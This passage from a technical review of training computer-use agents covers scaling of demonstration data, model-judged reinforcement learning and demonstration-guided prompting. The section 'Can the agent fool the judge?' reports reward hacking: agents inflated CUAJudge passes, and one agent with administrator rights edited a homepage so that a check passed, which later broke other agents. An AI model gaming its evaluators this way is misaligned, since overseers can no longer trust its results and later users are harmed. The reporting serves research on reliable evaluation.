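| Fine-tuning | PaLM 2S | 13,604 | 71.5% | 86.6% |

These tests used a random sample of 500 steps to save money. Roughly 230 of the steps came from familiar apps and tasks. With so few steps, each score has a standard error of about three percentage points.

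### Where the two methods cross

Five examples raised Gemini's high-level score by 17 points, and a hundred examples did no better. The same five-example prompt made no difference to the low-level score, even though the agent had to write its actions in the same format, so the examples probably did more than demonstrate the format. They may have shown how annotators usually break up a goal. GPT-4 Turbo did just as well without examples when the prompt asked it to reason, but it is a different model, and Li and colleagues didn't try adding examples to that prompt.

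The few-shot agents might have done better with different examples. Theirs were single steps picked at random from different demonstrations, whereas Synapse's prompts used whole attempts at similar tasks. But choosing similar examples made little difference to Synapse on real websites, so this alone is unlikely to have closed the 30-point gap.

On high-level instructions, fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations scored slightly below the best prompts, and fine-tuning on 1,000 scored clearly higher than them. A straight line between those two results puts the crossover at about 150 demonstrations, but given the margin of error, it could be under 100 or several hundred.

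On low-level instructions, fine-tuning on five demonstrations raised PaLM 2S from 45.5% to 57.1%, about level with the best result from prompting a larger model (56.7%). Fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations put it about 20 points ahead of that result.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because it compares a fine-tuned PaLM 2S with a prompted Gemini rather than testing both methods on the same model. The difference in model size put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, but the smaller, fine-tuned PaLM 2S still performed better.

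### From one step to a whole task

A user cares about whether the alarm is set, and one wrong step can prevent that. Li and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect". If an agent gets each step right with probability $s$, and its mistakes are independent of each other, then it completes a task of $k$ steps with probability

$$P = s^k$$

An agent that should complete 95% of five-step tasks therefore needs a step accuracy of about 99%, because $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. The best fine-tuned agent was a long way from that:

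| Test | Step accuracy | Five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, in domain | 71.5% | 19% |
| High-level, out of domain | 58.5% | 7% |
| Low-level, in domain | 86.6% | 49% |
| Low-level, out of domain | 77.5% | 28% |

The out-of-domain scores are averages over three tests, which use apps, tasks and app categories absent from the training data. The low-level rows show how the agent would perform if a person or a perfect planner supplied every step. Even then, it would fail about half of the five-step tasks in familiar apps.

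The formula is a fair approximation. On the full test set, the fine-tuned agent's step accuracy was between 64% and 71% on five-step and six-step tasks. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that the agent would get every step right in 11% to 18% of five-step tasks and 7% to 13% of six-step tasks. It actually did so in 21.3% and 7.6%, respectively.

But agents fail at some steps much more often than others. Li and colleagues added a final action to every task, in which the agent declares that it has finished. With high-level instructions, the agent did this correctly only 38.6% of the time, and in almost a third of cases it tried to scroll instead. So it could get at most about 39% of tasks entirely right, however well it did on the other steps. Training agents better on when to stop could help more than simply adding more demonstrations.

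### The projections

In domain, high-level accuracy rose by about 13 points each time the number of demonstrations grew tenfold. Li and colleagues fitted a line of the form

$$A(n) = a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where $A$ is step accuracy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. They then extended the line to see where it would reach their targets:

| Target | In domain | Out of domain |
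|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps | 1 million | 60 million |
| 99% of high-level steps, or 95% of five-step tasks | 2 million | 150 million |

The paper's conclusion gives 1 million instead of 500,000 for low-level steps in domain. A line fitted to the published scores reaches 95% at about 470,000, so 500,000 seems to be right.

Twenty annotators took a year to record 15,283 demonstrations. At that rate, the same team would need about 130 years to record 2 million and nearly 10,000 years to record 150 million. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning might be workable, though expensive, for familiar apps, but may not be enough by itself for high-level tasks in unfamiliar ones.

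### How much weight can the projections bear?

The out-of-domain estimate of 150 million demonstrations is about 11,000 times the size of the largest dataset tested, so small changes in the fitted line change it greatly. Refitting the line to the published averages gives about 200 million.

The line itself is also doubtful, because the gains were shrinking:

| Demonstrations | High-level accuracy, out of domain | Gain from the previous row |
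|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.4% | |
| 100 | 42.3% | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 8.7 points |
| 10,000 | 57.8% | 6.8 points |

If every further tenfold increase in data added 6.8 points, the agent would need more than ten billion demonstrations to reach 99%. If the gains instead kept shrinking at the same pace, accuracy would level off at around 80%, however much of this kind of data was added.

Li and colleagues also changed the training setup for runs with 1,000 or more demonstrations, giving LoRA more trainable weights. With the full dataset, this raised in-domain accuracy, measured on the kinds of apps the agent had trained on, from 65.5% to 70.8%, but left the out-of-domain average at about 59%.

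The projections could also be too pessimistic because PaLM 2S was a small model and received only text, which many apps supply poorly. Trained on the full dataset, it scored 82.5% on high-level steps in Google's apps and 58.7% in other companies' apps. On low-level steps, the difference was less than two points. An agent that can also see the screen may depend less on how carefully developers label its elements.

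The scoring gives no credit for recovering from a mistake or for taking another valid route. On a real phone, an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again, but here the step counts as wrong. But the agent also starts every step from the screen that the annotator reached, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes, which agents trained by imitation tend to handle badly.

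Errors in the recordings matter most for the 99% target. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is ambiguous, allows several valid actions or has the wrong answer. In one case, the agent was looking for literature-themed art and the results were already on the screen, but the recorded action was a swipe to the left. An agent can't reach 99% on such data unless it learns to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

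Leung and colleagues corrected the high-level test in two stages, which raised the score of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large model from Alibaba, from 61.2% to 76.5%. Most of that gain came from the first stage, which counted any click inside the right element as correct. Li and colleagues already scored clicks this way, so only the second stage, which corrected the tasks themselves, is relevant to their scores. It added between 3 and 6 points for the five models tested. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers looked for errors only in tasks that three strong agents had all failed. They could therefore find correct answers marked wrong, but not the reverse.

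### What later models score

Scores on AndroidControl have risen since 2024, but the high-level test is still difficult. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-JEPA*, collected results from several papers and added one of their own:

| Model | High-level | Low-level | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S, 13,604 demonstrations | 70.8% | 83.2% | In domain |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4,000 demonstrations | 70.9% | 91.0% | In domain |
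| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.8% | 77.7% | All test sets |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.4% | 93.7% | Not stated |
| UI-TARS-7B | 74.4% | 91.8% | Not stated |
| UI-Venus-Navi-7B | 75.2% | 85.1% | All test sets |

The figures for PaLM 2S differ slightly from those above because they come from the full in-domain test. UI-TARS and UI-Venus are specialised agents, while the Qwen models listed without a demonstration count are general models that can also operate a screen. The papers don't all use the same scoring rules, so differences of a few points mean little.

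UI-Venus-Navi's score of 75.2% includes unfamiliar apps, where PaLM 2S scored about 59%, so the improvement over PaLM 2S is larger than it looks. The score is still far below 99%. Under the same assumptions as before, a model with that score would complete about 24% of five-step tasks.

The second row gives a result for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,000 demonstrations and matched PaLM 2S, which was trained on 13,604, even though their scoring was stricter. Their agent received screenshots as well as text, so the better model and the additional input may both have contributed. Together they may have cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three or more, but a similar cut to a projection of 2 million would still leave hundreds of thousands.

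Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, found that newer models' accuracy also rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. They recorded 16,080 tasks in 674 Chinese apps and fine-tuned a version of UI-TARS on the full training set and on subsets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 demonstrations. They found the same trend with a Qwen model. The pattern therefore isn't limited to PaLM 2S or to text descriptions of the screen, although this study doesn't test it anywhere near a million demonstrations.

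Qu and colleagues used the same demonstrations to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for matching the recorded action. Reinforcement learning was slightly better in familiar apps and much better in unfamiliar ones, so the 150 million figure may partly reflect the limits of supervised fine-tuning.

### A few hundred recordings and a stronger model

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with only 312 human demonstrations. Two people recorded them on Windows computers in one day, spending about three minutes on each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then wrote a plausible reason for every action.

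The next stage added most of the training data. At each step of a recording, He and colleagues gave Claude the screenshot and the person's earlier actions, and collected nine suggestions for what to do next. For instance, if the person had saved a file through a menu, Claude might suggest a keyboard shortcut. The suggestions were not carried out, so no one checked whether they would have worked. Together with the person's own action, they made ten actions per step, which turned the 312 recordings into 27,000 training samples.

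They used these samples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-72B and called the result PC Agent-E. Its success rate on 141 Windows tasks rose from 14.9% to 36.0%, a relative gain of 141%. Unlike the AndroidControl scores, these come from whole tasks on a working computer. He and colleagues also trained the same model on other combinations of data:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings, with reasons written by Claude | 17.2% |
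| 3,120 complete attempts by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 complete attempts by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human recordings with nine suggestions from Claude at each step | 36.0% |

The human recordings alone added 2.3 points, which is about three tasks and could be chance. Even that version used reasons written by Claude. Claude's own attempts added 11.3 points, and combining them with the human recordings made little further difference.

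The best result came from having Claude suggest actions at each screen of a human recording. Every screen in these recordings lies on a route that led to success. When Claude works alone, a mistake can take it to a screen from which it never recovers, and all its later actions become poor training examples. Training on the suggestions scored about nine points higher than training on human recordings and Claude's own attempts side by side. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude's own attempts, because He and colleagues trained on all 3,120 without removing those that failed.

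The suggestions were also much quicker to collect. They took three hours, while Claude's complete attempts took about 900 hours on the same hardware because each one needed a running virtual machine.

PC Agent-E scored higher than its teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 32.6% of the tasks. The difference is only about five tasks out of 141, so it is weak evidence that PC Agent-E is the better agent.

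### What the 312 recordings didn't teach

He et al. examined 50 tasks on which training had turned a failure into a success. PC Agent-E had improved mainly at planning, including checking its work and correcting mistakes. They saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of particular programs or its ability to click in the right place. PC Agent-E still completed only 4.8% of the tasks in LibreOffice, an office suite.

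Training the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 27,000 samples raised its success rate only from 5.0% to 6.4%. This suggests that the method works best on a model that can already use the software.

The agent also had a weakness that came from its short recordings, over 90% of which had 15 steps or fewer. Allowing it 30 steps per attempt instead of 15 raised its success rate from 26.9% to 36.0%, but allowing 50 lowered the rate to 31.4%. It often failed to detect that it had finished the task and continued, undoing its work. The agent trained on AndroidControl also had trouble detecting the end of a task.

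Some of the improvement carried over to Linux. On the OSWorld tasks that can be completed, success rose from 4.4% to 10.9%. The overall score rose less, from 11.1% to 14.9%, because OSWorld also contains impossible tasks, on which an agent gets full marks for giving up, and the untrained model gave up more often.

PC Agent-E used 44 times fewer demonstrations than the largest AndroidControl run, but the gap in training examples is much smaller. PC Agent-E's 27,000 training samples are about a third of the roughly 75,000 recorded steps in AndroidControl's training set. Most of the saving in human work came from having Claude produce nine tenths of those samples.

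### Better examples for finding things on the screen

Better data can also reduce the number of examples needed. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the GroundNext models only for grounding, which means finding the point to click given a screenshot and a request such as "Open a new tab". They used 700,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 9 million for JEDI, an earlier grounding model. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter GroundNext averaged 69.2% across five benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for JEDI.

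One of the five benchmarks uses much the same programs as GroundNext's training data. Without it, the lead shrinks from 13 points to 8.

Feizi and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets, with identical settings, to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Their own dataset produced the highest average score, even when the benchmark covering the same programs was excluded. The number of examples and the choice of model can't explain that result.

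However, "quality" here covers both dense labelling and a focus on desktop software. People labelled almost every visible element in the screenshots, including the small icons that automatic methods tend to miss, for an average of 64 elements per screen compared with 7 in JEDI's data. The screenshots all come from desktop software, which suits benchmarks that mainly test desktop tasks. On ScreenSpot-v2, which includes phones and websites, GroundNext scored 89.3%, below JEDI's 91.7%. Part of GroundNext's advantage may therefore come from how closely its training data matches the tests.

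The saving is in training examples, but probably not in human effort. Annotators carried out more than 10,000 tasks and labelled 3.56 million elements, whereas JEDI's builders generated interfaces automatically.

Good grounding helps an agent that already plans well. Prompted on its own, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. When o3 planned and the 3-billion-parameter GroundNext chose where to click, the pair completed 50.6%. With the larger JEDI in place of GroundNext, o3 completed 51.0%. Fine-tuning supplied a skill that examples in a prompt hadn't provided.

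### Data quality or a stronger teacher?

Most of the gain in PC Agent-E comes from the teacher model, Claude. Without Claude's actions, the improvement was 2.3 points instead of 21. The human recordings still mattered because they determined which screens Claude saw, and nine of the 21 points appeared only when Claude's suggestions followed a human route. Nobody has tested the same method with a weaker teacher or with people supplying the alternative actions, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from Claude's ability and how much from having ten answers per screen instead of one.

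GroundNext is better evidence that data quality matters. A language model wrote the instructions for its examples, but people had identified the elements to click. The equal-sized comparison shows that such examples can improve a model's ability to locate the right element more than the same number of automatically produced ones. It doesn't test planning, which is where PC Agent-E improved most.

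In a third case, Leung and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Magma-R1, a 3-billion-parameter agent, on 2,400 samples from their corrected data. They compared it with Infi-GUI-R1, which had trained on 31,000 uncorrected samples. Magma-R1 scored 75.3% on the corrected high-level test and Infi-GUI-R1 scored 70.7%. On the original test, they scored 57.6% and 59.0%. Matching an agent trained on 13 times as much data is impressive on either test, but Magma-R1's lead on the corrected test could partly reflect training on samples corrected in the same way. The two agents' training methods also differed, so the effect of the cleaner data remains uncertain.

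These small datasets were all used to fine-tune models that other developers had already trained extensively. Developers who train broad agents still use much more data. For example, *LLaDA-UI*, a September 2026 paper, describes fine-tuning on more than 6 million samples from phones, desktops and the web.

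## Does reinforcement learning still need a reward function for every task?

In 2023, Kim and colleagues objected that training an agent for a new task by imitation took too many demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning required someone to write a reward function for that task. Their prompting method, RCI, needed a few examples and no reward function. The objection to reinforcement learning is now much weaker, because developers can have a model judge the agent's attempts or write the checks. Reinforcement learning still requires judgments that are right often enough, a starting model that sometimes succeeds, and a large number of attempts.

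### Why hand-written checks don't extend to ordinary software

A MiniWoB++ page and its reward function come from the same developers, so the function can read the answer from the page. Office software doesn't come with such a function, so Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *COMPUTERRL*, had annotators write checks for desktop tasks. Under their guidelines, if the task is to capitalise the first letter of every sentence, an annotator prepares a document with lowercase sentences, makes a correct version, and chooses a function that compares the agent's file with it. The annotator also lists the properties to compare if formatting matters, and makes sure that an agent can't pass by leaving the file unchanged.

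*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of such checks. A check can't anticipate every valid answer, and no rule can decide whether a drawing is acceptable. A check may also stop working when the program is updated, and a stored answer, such as the name of a company's CEO, can go out of date. Written rules and a model-based judge disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 recorded attempts. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48 of those 71.

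### One round of training, step by step

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, trained an Android agent without writing a check for any task. They started with AutoUI, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations. For each of two groups of tasks, they first trained it on about 500 of its own earlier attempts, then on about 1,000 new ones. Training on new attempts repeats four steps:

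1. The agent attempts a task on an emulated phone, such as "Go to ebay.com, search for 'asus zenbook'". Up to 64 phones run at once.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro judges from the screen whether the agent has succeeded. Its prompt includes a few attempts that people have labelled. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The system estimates the advantage of each attempt and each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected.
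4. Training makes the actions with a high enough advantage more likely.

The third step uses two small networks that predict the chance of success. One takes only the instruction as input. If it predicts a 90% chance that the agent will open walmart.com, a success has an advantage of only 0.1. A success at an eBay search with a predicted chance of 30% has an advantage of 0.7. The system keeps the attempts with the highest advantages, so it trains little on tasks the agent has already mastered.

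The other network also sees the screen. For an action at step $h$, before the last step, the advantage is

$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h}r + \left(1-\lambda^{H-h}r\right)\left[V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the final reward, $V(s_h)$ is the predicted chance of success from the current screen, $H$ is the step limit, and $\lambda$ reduces the credit early actions get for the final result. The system keeps actions with an advantage above $1/H$. In a failed attempt, $r$ is zero, so the advantage depends only on the change in the prediction. With a limit of ten steps, opening the search box would be kept if it raised the predicted chance from 30% to 50%, while tapping an advertisement probably would not.

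The update uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, so the agent in effect imitates the best parts of its own attempts. On shopping tasks, its success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%. A simpler method that copied all successful attempts, without these two networks, reached 57.8%, so most of the gain came from practising and keeping what worked.

Gemini supplied both the rewards and these scores, so the agent could have learned to get high scores from Gemini without doing the tasks. People who checked the results put the starting model at 18.8% and the best trained run at 68.8%, which largely rules that out. Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% for Gemini, but they compared its overall success rates with those from people, and wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in such rates. Gemini may therefore have misjudged individual attempts more than 2.8% of the time.

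Practice helped most consistently with recovering from mistakes, which agents had learned poorly from demonstrations. One agent trained only on demonstrations opened the voice input by accident and never got out of it. Bai and colleagues also found that an agent's performance fell within days as websites changed, unless it kept training. With a general judge, the agent can keep training without anyone rewriting checks for each site.

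### Judging desktop tasks

The judge in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* is a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. Its accuracy varied between operating systems. On Linux, it was right about 61% of the time, marking about half of the successes as failures and about a quarter of the failures as successes.

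The researchers tried to correct for these errors. If $e_+$ is the share of successes that the judge misses and $e_-$ is the share of failures that it passes, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. With the Linux error rates, a pass becomes a reward of about 3.3 and a fail becomes about −1.1. These average out to 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures. These are the success rates with a separate agent for each operating system:

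| Test | Before training | Judge's verdicts as rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The average gain with corrected rewards was 12.6 points. Why the correction helped is less clear, because it stretches and shifts all rewards in the same way, which, discounting aside, doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. The extra gain may come from how the training algorithm responds to the size of rewards, or partly from chance.

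This method doesn't need a check for each training task, but it needs true outcomes for a separate set of tasks to estimate the judge's errors. Those errors may also change as the agent improves and reaches different screens.

### Agents that set their own tasks

Even with a judge, an agent needs tasks to practise on. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. The model receives a description of an unfamiliar program's opening screen and writes a short guidebook and some simple tasks. The agent attempts the tasks, a second model judges each step, and the first model uses the results to extend the guidebook and set harder tasks. After three rounds for each of five programs, and further training to combine what the agents had learned, the success rate on OSWorld tasks in those programs rose from 11.3% to 34.5%.

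The agent improved only when it was trained with the more accurate judge. In the code editor VS Code, its success rate started at 13.0%. Training with an off-the-shelf judge lowered it to 11.6%, while training with the specially trained judge raised it to 34.8%. Of the OSWorld task attempts that the off-the-shelf judge passed, only 27% were real successes, compared with 74% for the specially trained judge.

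This may also explain why the unreliable Linux judge was still useful. About two thirds of the attempts it passed were real successes, so most of its rewards went to the right behaviour. The comparison is rough, because that share also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

A capable judge benefits from seeing every screenshot. For example, a message that a flight is booked doesn't show whether the agent chose the right date. Sun and colleagues trained their judge on 860 evaluations by GPT-4o, so here too a stronger model replaced human work. Their test tasks take a person fewer than 20 steps, and longer tasks would be harder to judge and to learn from.

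### Producing checkable tasks in bulk

ComputerRL still uses written checks, but for a large collection of tasks. Ten annotators turned general instructions into precise tasks with checks, and Lai and colleagues expanded the collection to about 8,000. Several language models attempted the tasks, and the researchers used the checks to select the successful attempts, which contained over 180,000 steps. The agent learned to imitate these attempts before starting reinforcement learning.

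One version, built on Qwen2.5-14B, succeeded on 15.2% of OSWorld tasks before training, 31.9% after imitation and 42.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning. Progress then stalled because the agent's actions had become too uniform. Fine-tuning on a varied selection of its own successes restored some variety, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 45.8%. Besides clicking and typing, the agent could control programs through functions that a language model had written for the project, which made the tasks easier than they would be with only a mouse and keyboard.

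Models can also write the checks. In *UI-Mate*, every generated task has to satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0)=0,\qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*)=1$$

where $R$ is the check, $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the computer's state at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a state in which the task is complete. A check for the capitalisation task must fail the original document and pass the corrected one. A bad check that looks only for a change in the file would do that too, so a second stage tests whether the check really matches the instruction.

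*SCALECUA* (2026) describes a similar process in which one model proposes tasks, another writes the checks and a third reviews them. The process produced over 24,000 checkable tasks and nearly 3,000 high-quality ones for reinforcement learning. *OpenComputer* (2026) generates a set of checking tools for each application and builds tasks around them. Breadth is still a problem. According to *CUA-Gym* (2026), no earlier project had combined reliable automatic checks, a wide range of desktop software and a large variety of tasks.

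### How much imitation before reinforcement learning?

These projects mostly start with a model that has already learned by imitation. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, measured how best to divide computation between the two stages. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first imitated successful attempts by the larger Llama 3.3 70B, then practised on its own. Besides 30 MiniWoB++ tasks, they used WorkArena, a set of 33 office tasks in business software:

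| Model | MiniWoB++, new versions of training tasks | WorkArena, new versions of training tasks | WorkArena, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 29.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Large model | 63.2% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

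Imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked best, though on unfamiliar WorkArena tasks its advantage over imitation alone was within the margin of error. On MiniWoB++, switching to reinforcement learning partway through matched the best result of pure imitation with about 55% of the computation, including the computation spent on the large model's failed attempts. It was best to switch early, but not immediately.

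The training algorithm helps to explain why reinforcement learning did so little by itself on WorkArena. Many of these projects use GRPO, which has the agent try the same task $G$ times and compares the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If all the attempts fail, no attempt is better than the others and the agent learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, that is 83% when $p$ is 20%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. A better judge doesn't solve this problem. Even after both stages, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved.

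### Reinforcement learning from 136 examples

Some reinforcement learning needs no attempts at whole tasks. Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 136 single steps, such as "Click the menu icon in the top left corner". The model suggests several answers, and one function scores them all:

$$R = R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{click}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The model earns a point for choosing the right type of action, another for clicking inside the right element, and a further reward for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format. The same reward function works for every example, but each example needs a labelled answer, which is the same information as one step of a demonstration.

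On ScreenSpot, a test of finding the right place to click, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 83.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples reached 75.7%. The training clicks came from ScreenSpot's phone section, so the phone scores are suspect, but accuracy also rose on websites and desktop programs, including from 43.2% to 73.3% on website icons. A later version with about 2,000 examples and a different training procedure averaged 89.2%.

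Lu and colleagues chose the 136 examples from a larger labelled pool that included 1,000 AndroidControl demonstrations, and kept only hard ones that the model had got wrong. The result shows that a few well-chosen examples can improve single actions, but it doesn't show whether the agent completes more tasks. *GUI-R1* (2025) applies similar rewards to high-level instructions, where the model has to work out the next step itself.

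### Can the agent fool the judge?

An agent in training looks for whatever earns a reward, including the judge's mistakes. Wan and colleagues measured this by recording two verdicts on every training attempt, one from the judge that supplied the rewards and one from OSWorld's written check. These are the changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points:

| Judge | Rise in passes by the judge | Rise in passes by the written check | Difference |
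|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

With CUAJudge, most of the apparent improvement probably came from the agent learning what the judge would accept. Errors in the written checks may explain some of the 25-point difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the difference is much smaller with the other judges.

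Wan and colleagues also trained agents on the same tasks with either SeekJudge or the written checks as the reward. On separate test tasks scored by the written checks, agents trained with SeekJudge had an average success rate 3.3 percentage points higher. That difference is nearly three times the standard error, although each kind of software had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. SeekJudge gives partial credit, which may help the agent learn. It still relied partly on written checks, because its scores were calibrated using about 1,000 attempts labelled by those checks. In one test without this calibration, training with SeekJudge still gave better results than training with the written checks, at 36.5% versus 30.4%.

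A judge that relies on screenshots can miss some of what happened on the computer. *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that a judge should therefore inspect the computer after the attempt. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites an experiment in which letting a judge run read-only checks raised its accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%.

Agents can also exploit written checks. Vattikonda and colleagues found that when asked to order hardware, an agent with administrator rights edited its homepage to add a link straight to the order form. This satisfied the check, but the changes remained and later caused other agents to fail. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes rule-based rewards as narrower than a model's judgement but more reproducible.

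### Does the objection of 2023 still hold?

Reinforcement learning no longer requires someone to write a reward function for each new task. DigiRL learned hundreds of shopping and search tasks with rewards from one general judge, and SEAgent also didn't need people to write the tasks.

Agents' own attempts at tasks have largely replaced demonstrations and hand-written rewards. DigiRL used about 1,500 attempts for each group of tasks, and the agents trained with SeekJudge used about 4,800 each. ComputerRL's settings imply roughly 184,000. Attempts use machine time instead of human time, and DigiRL's emulators could collect 1,000 in about ten hours. But *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) points out that practising in real apps is slow, expensive and prone to network problems, so it generates artificial ones instead.

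The objection still holds for someone automating one unusual task. Reinforcement learning would require a safe copy of the software, a way to judge whether the task was done correctly, and a model that already succeeds occasionally. A prompted agent can make its first attempt without any of these, but measuring how often it succeeds still requires a judge or some other check.

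## What does a demonstration in the prompt add to a model already trained to use computers?

Recent computer-control agents can already open menus and fill in spreadsheets, so they need demonstrations of basic skills less than agents did in 2023. A demonstration can still show what the instruction leaves out, such as the order in which a user does a job or how an unfamiliar program behaves. In tests from August 2026, one demonstration of the same task doubled UI-Mate's rate of complete success on a set of long office tasks. Demonstrations of related tasks have helped other agents less, mostly by two to seven percentage points.

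### From a recording to a checklist

The examples in RCI's prompts were plans a few lines long. A recording of real office work can contain hundreds of actions, and when UI-Mate received a whole recording, it could lose track of its current step and follow steps from a later stage. *UI-Mate* therefore describes a way to show the agent only the part it needs.

Before the agent starts, a vision-language model analyses the recording of the demonstration, which has a screenshot before and after every action. The model describes each action and how to recognise its target, then groups the actions into subtasks. Each subtask has a goal, a check for completion and a list of actions. The list contains no screen coordinates, so the agent can't simply replay it.

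One recording shows a person using Godot, a program for making games, to let a character fire bullets. It has 323 actions in seven subtasks. In one subtask, the person both writes the code that creates a bullet and attaches the bullet's file to the character. The subtask is complete when the code is in the script and the file's name appears in the character's settings.

At every step, the agent sees the goals of all seven subtasks, marked as done, current or still to do, but the detailed actions only for the current one. In the notation used earlier, it chooses

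$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid i,\, h_t,\, o_t,\, g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is this view of the demonstration. A pointer $n_t$ records which of the $N$ subtasks is current. When the screen passes the completion check, the agent issues a special action, "subtask complete", and the pointer moves on:

$$n_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\min(n_t+1,\,N) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is "subtask complete"}\\ n_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

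The agent may need three actions or thirty to finish a subtask, so the pointer tracks the agent's progress rather than its step count.

If the recording and the live screen differ, the agent is supposed to follow the screen. A pop-up may have appeared, for example, or a button may have moved. To prepare for such cases, UI-Mate was trained on demonstrations that matched the screen, some that partly conflicted with it, and irrelevant ones it should ignore. The training demonstrations also omitted minor actions such as scrolling and closing pop-ups, so the model had to infer them from the screenshot. In use, the agent gets the full list of actions, which worked better once it had learned not to copy the demonstration blindly.

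### One demonstration of the same task

*UI-Mate* compares the agent with and without a demonstration on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Measure | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks from OSWorkerBench | Complete success | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| The same 33 tasks | Score with partial credit | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| 30 OSWorld tasks | Task score | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 GameDev tasks | Task score | 76.8% | 81.2% |

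OSWorkerBench, from the same developers, has 33 long office tasks that each involve three to five applications. The agent tried each task three times, and complete successes rose from 17 to 35 out of 99 attempts. GameDev consists mainly of building a small game in Godot.

In all three sets, the demonstration showed the same task that the agent then had to do. The results therefore measure how well UI-Mate follows guidance, but can't show whether it would apply a procedure to a different task. They also leave out the work of producing the demonstrations, because a person or another agent has to complete each task before UI-Mate can benefit. For the 33 office tasks, the demonstrations were successful runs by a stronger agent.

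The demonstrations didn't include answers such as the values to enter. Human annotators had finished incomplete work and cut out mistakes, so an ordinary user's recording might be less clear.

The OSWorld result also comes from 30 of the benchmark's 369 tasks, which the developers chose because UI-Mate had failed them without a demonstration but a stronger agent could do them. These tasks left the most room for improvement. A 25-point gain on them would raise the score on the whole benchmark by only about 2 points.

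### What the demonstration told the agent

In one Godot task, the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level. The demonstration showed that the setting belonged on the reusable template that the game copies. The two actions look almost identical on screen, so the unguided agent wrongly concluded that it had finished. The agent could already find and attach a file, so the demonstration added information it lacked about how Godot organises a game.

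A demonstration can also show how much work a task involves. In one office task, the agent had to classify six emails from possible customers, then update a customer database, create calendar events and post messages for each promising customer. Without a demonstration, it classified all six emails correctly but followed up with only one of the two most promising customers. The demonstration showed the whole sequence being repeated for each chosen customer, without revealing which ones to choose. With it, the score rose from 53% to 98%, and the average attempt grew from 107 steps to 166.

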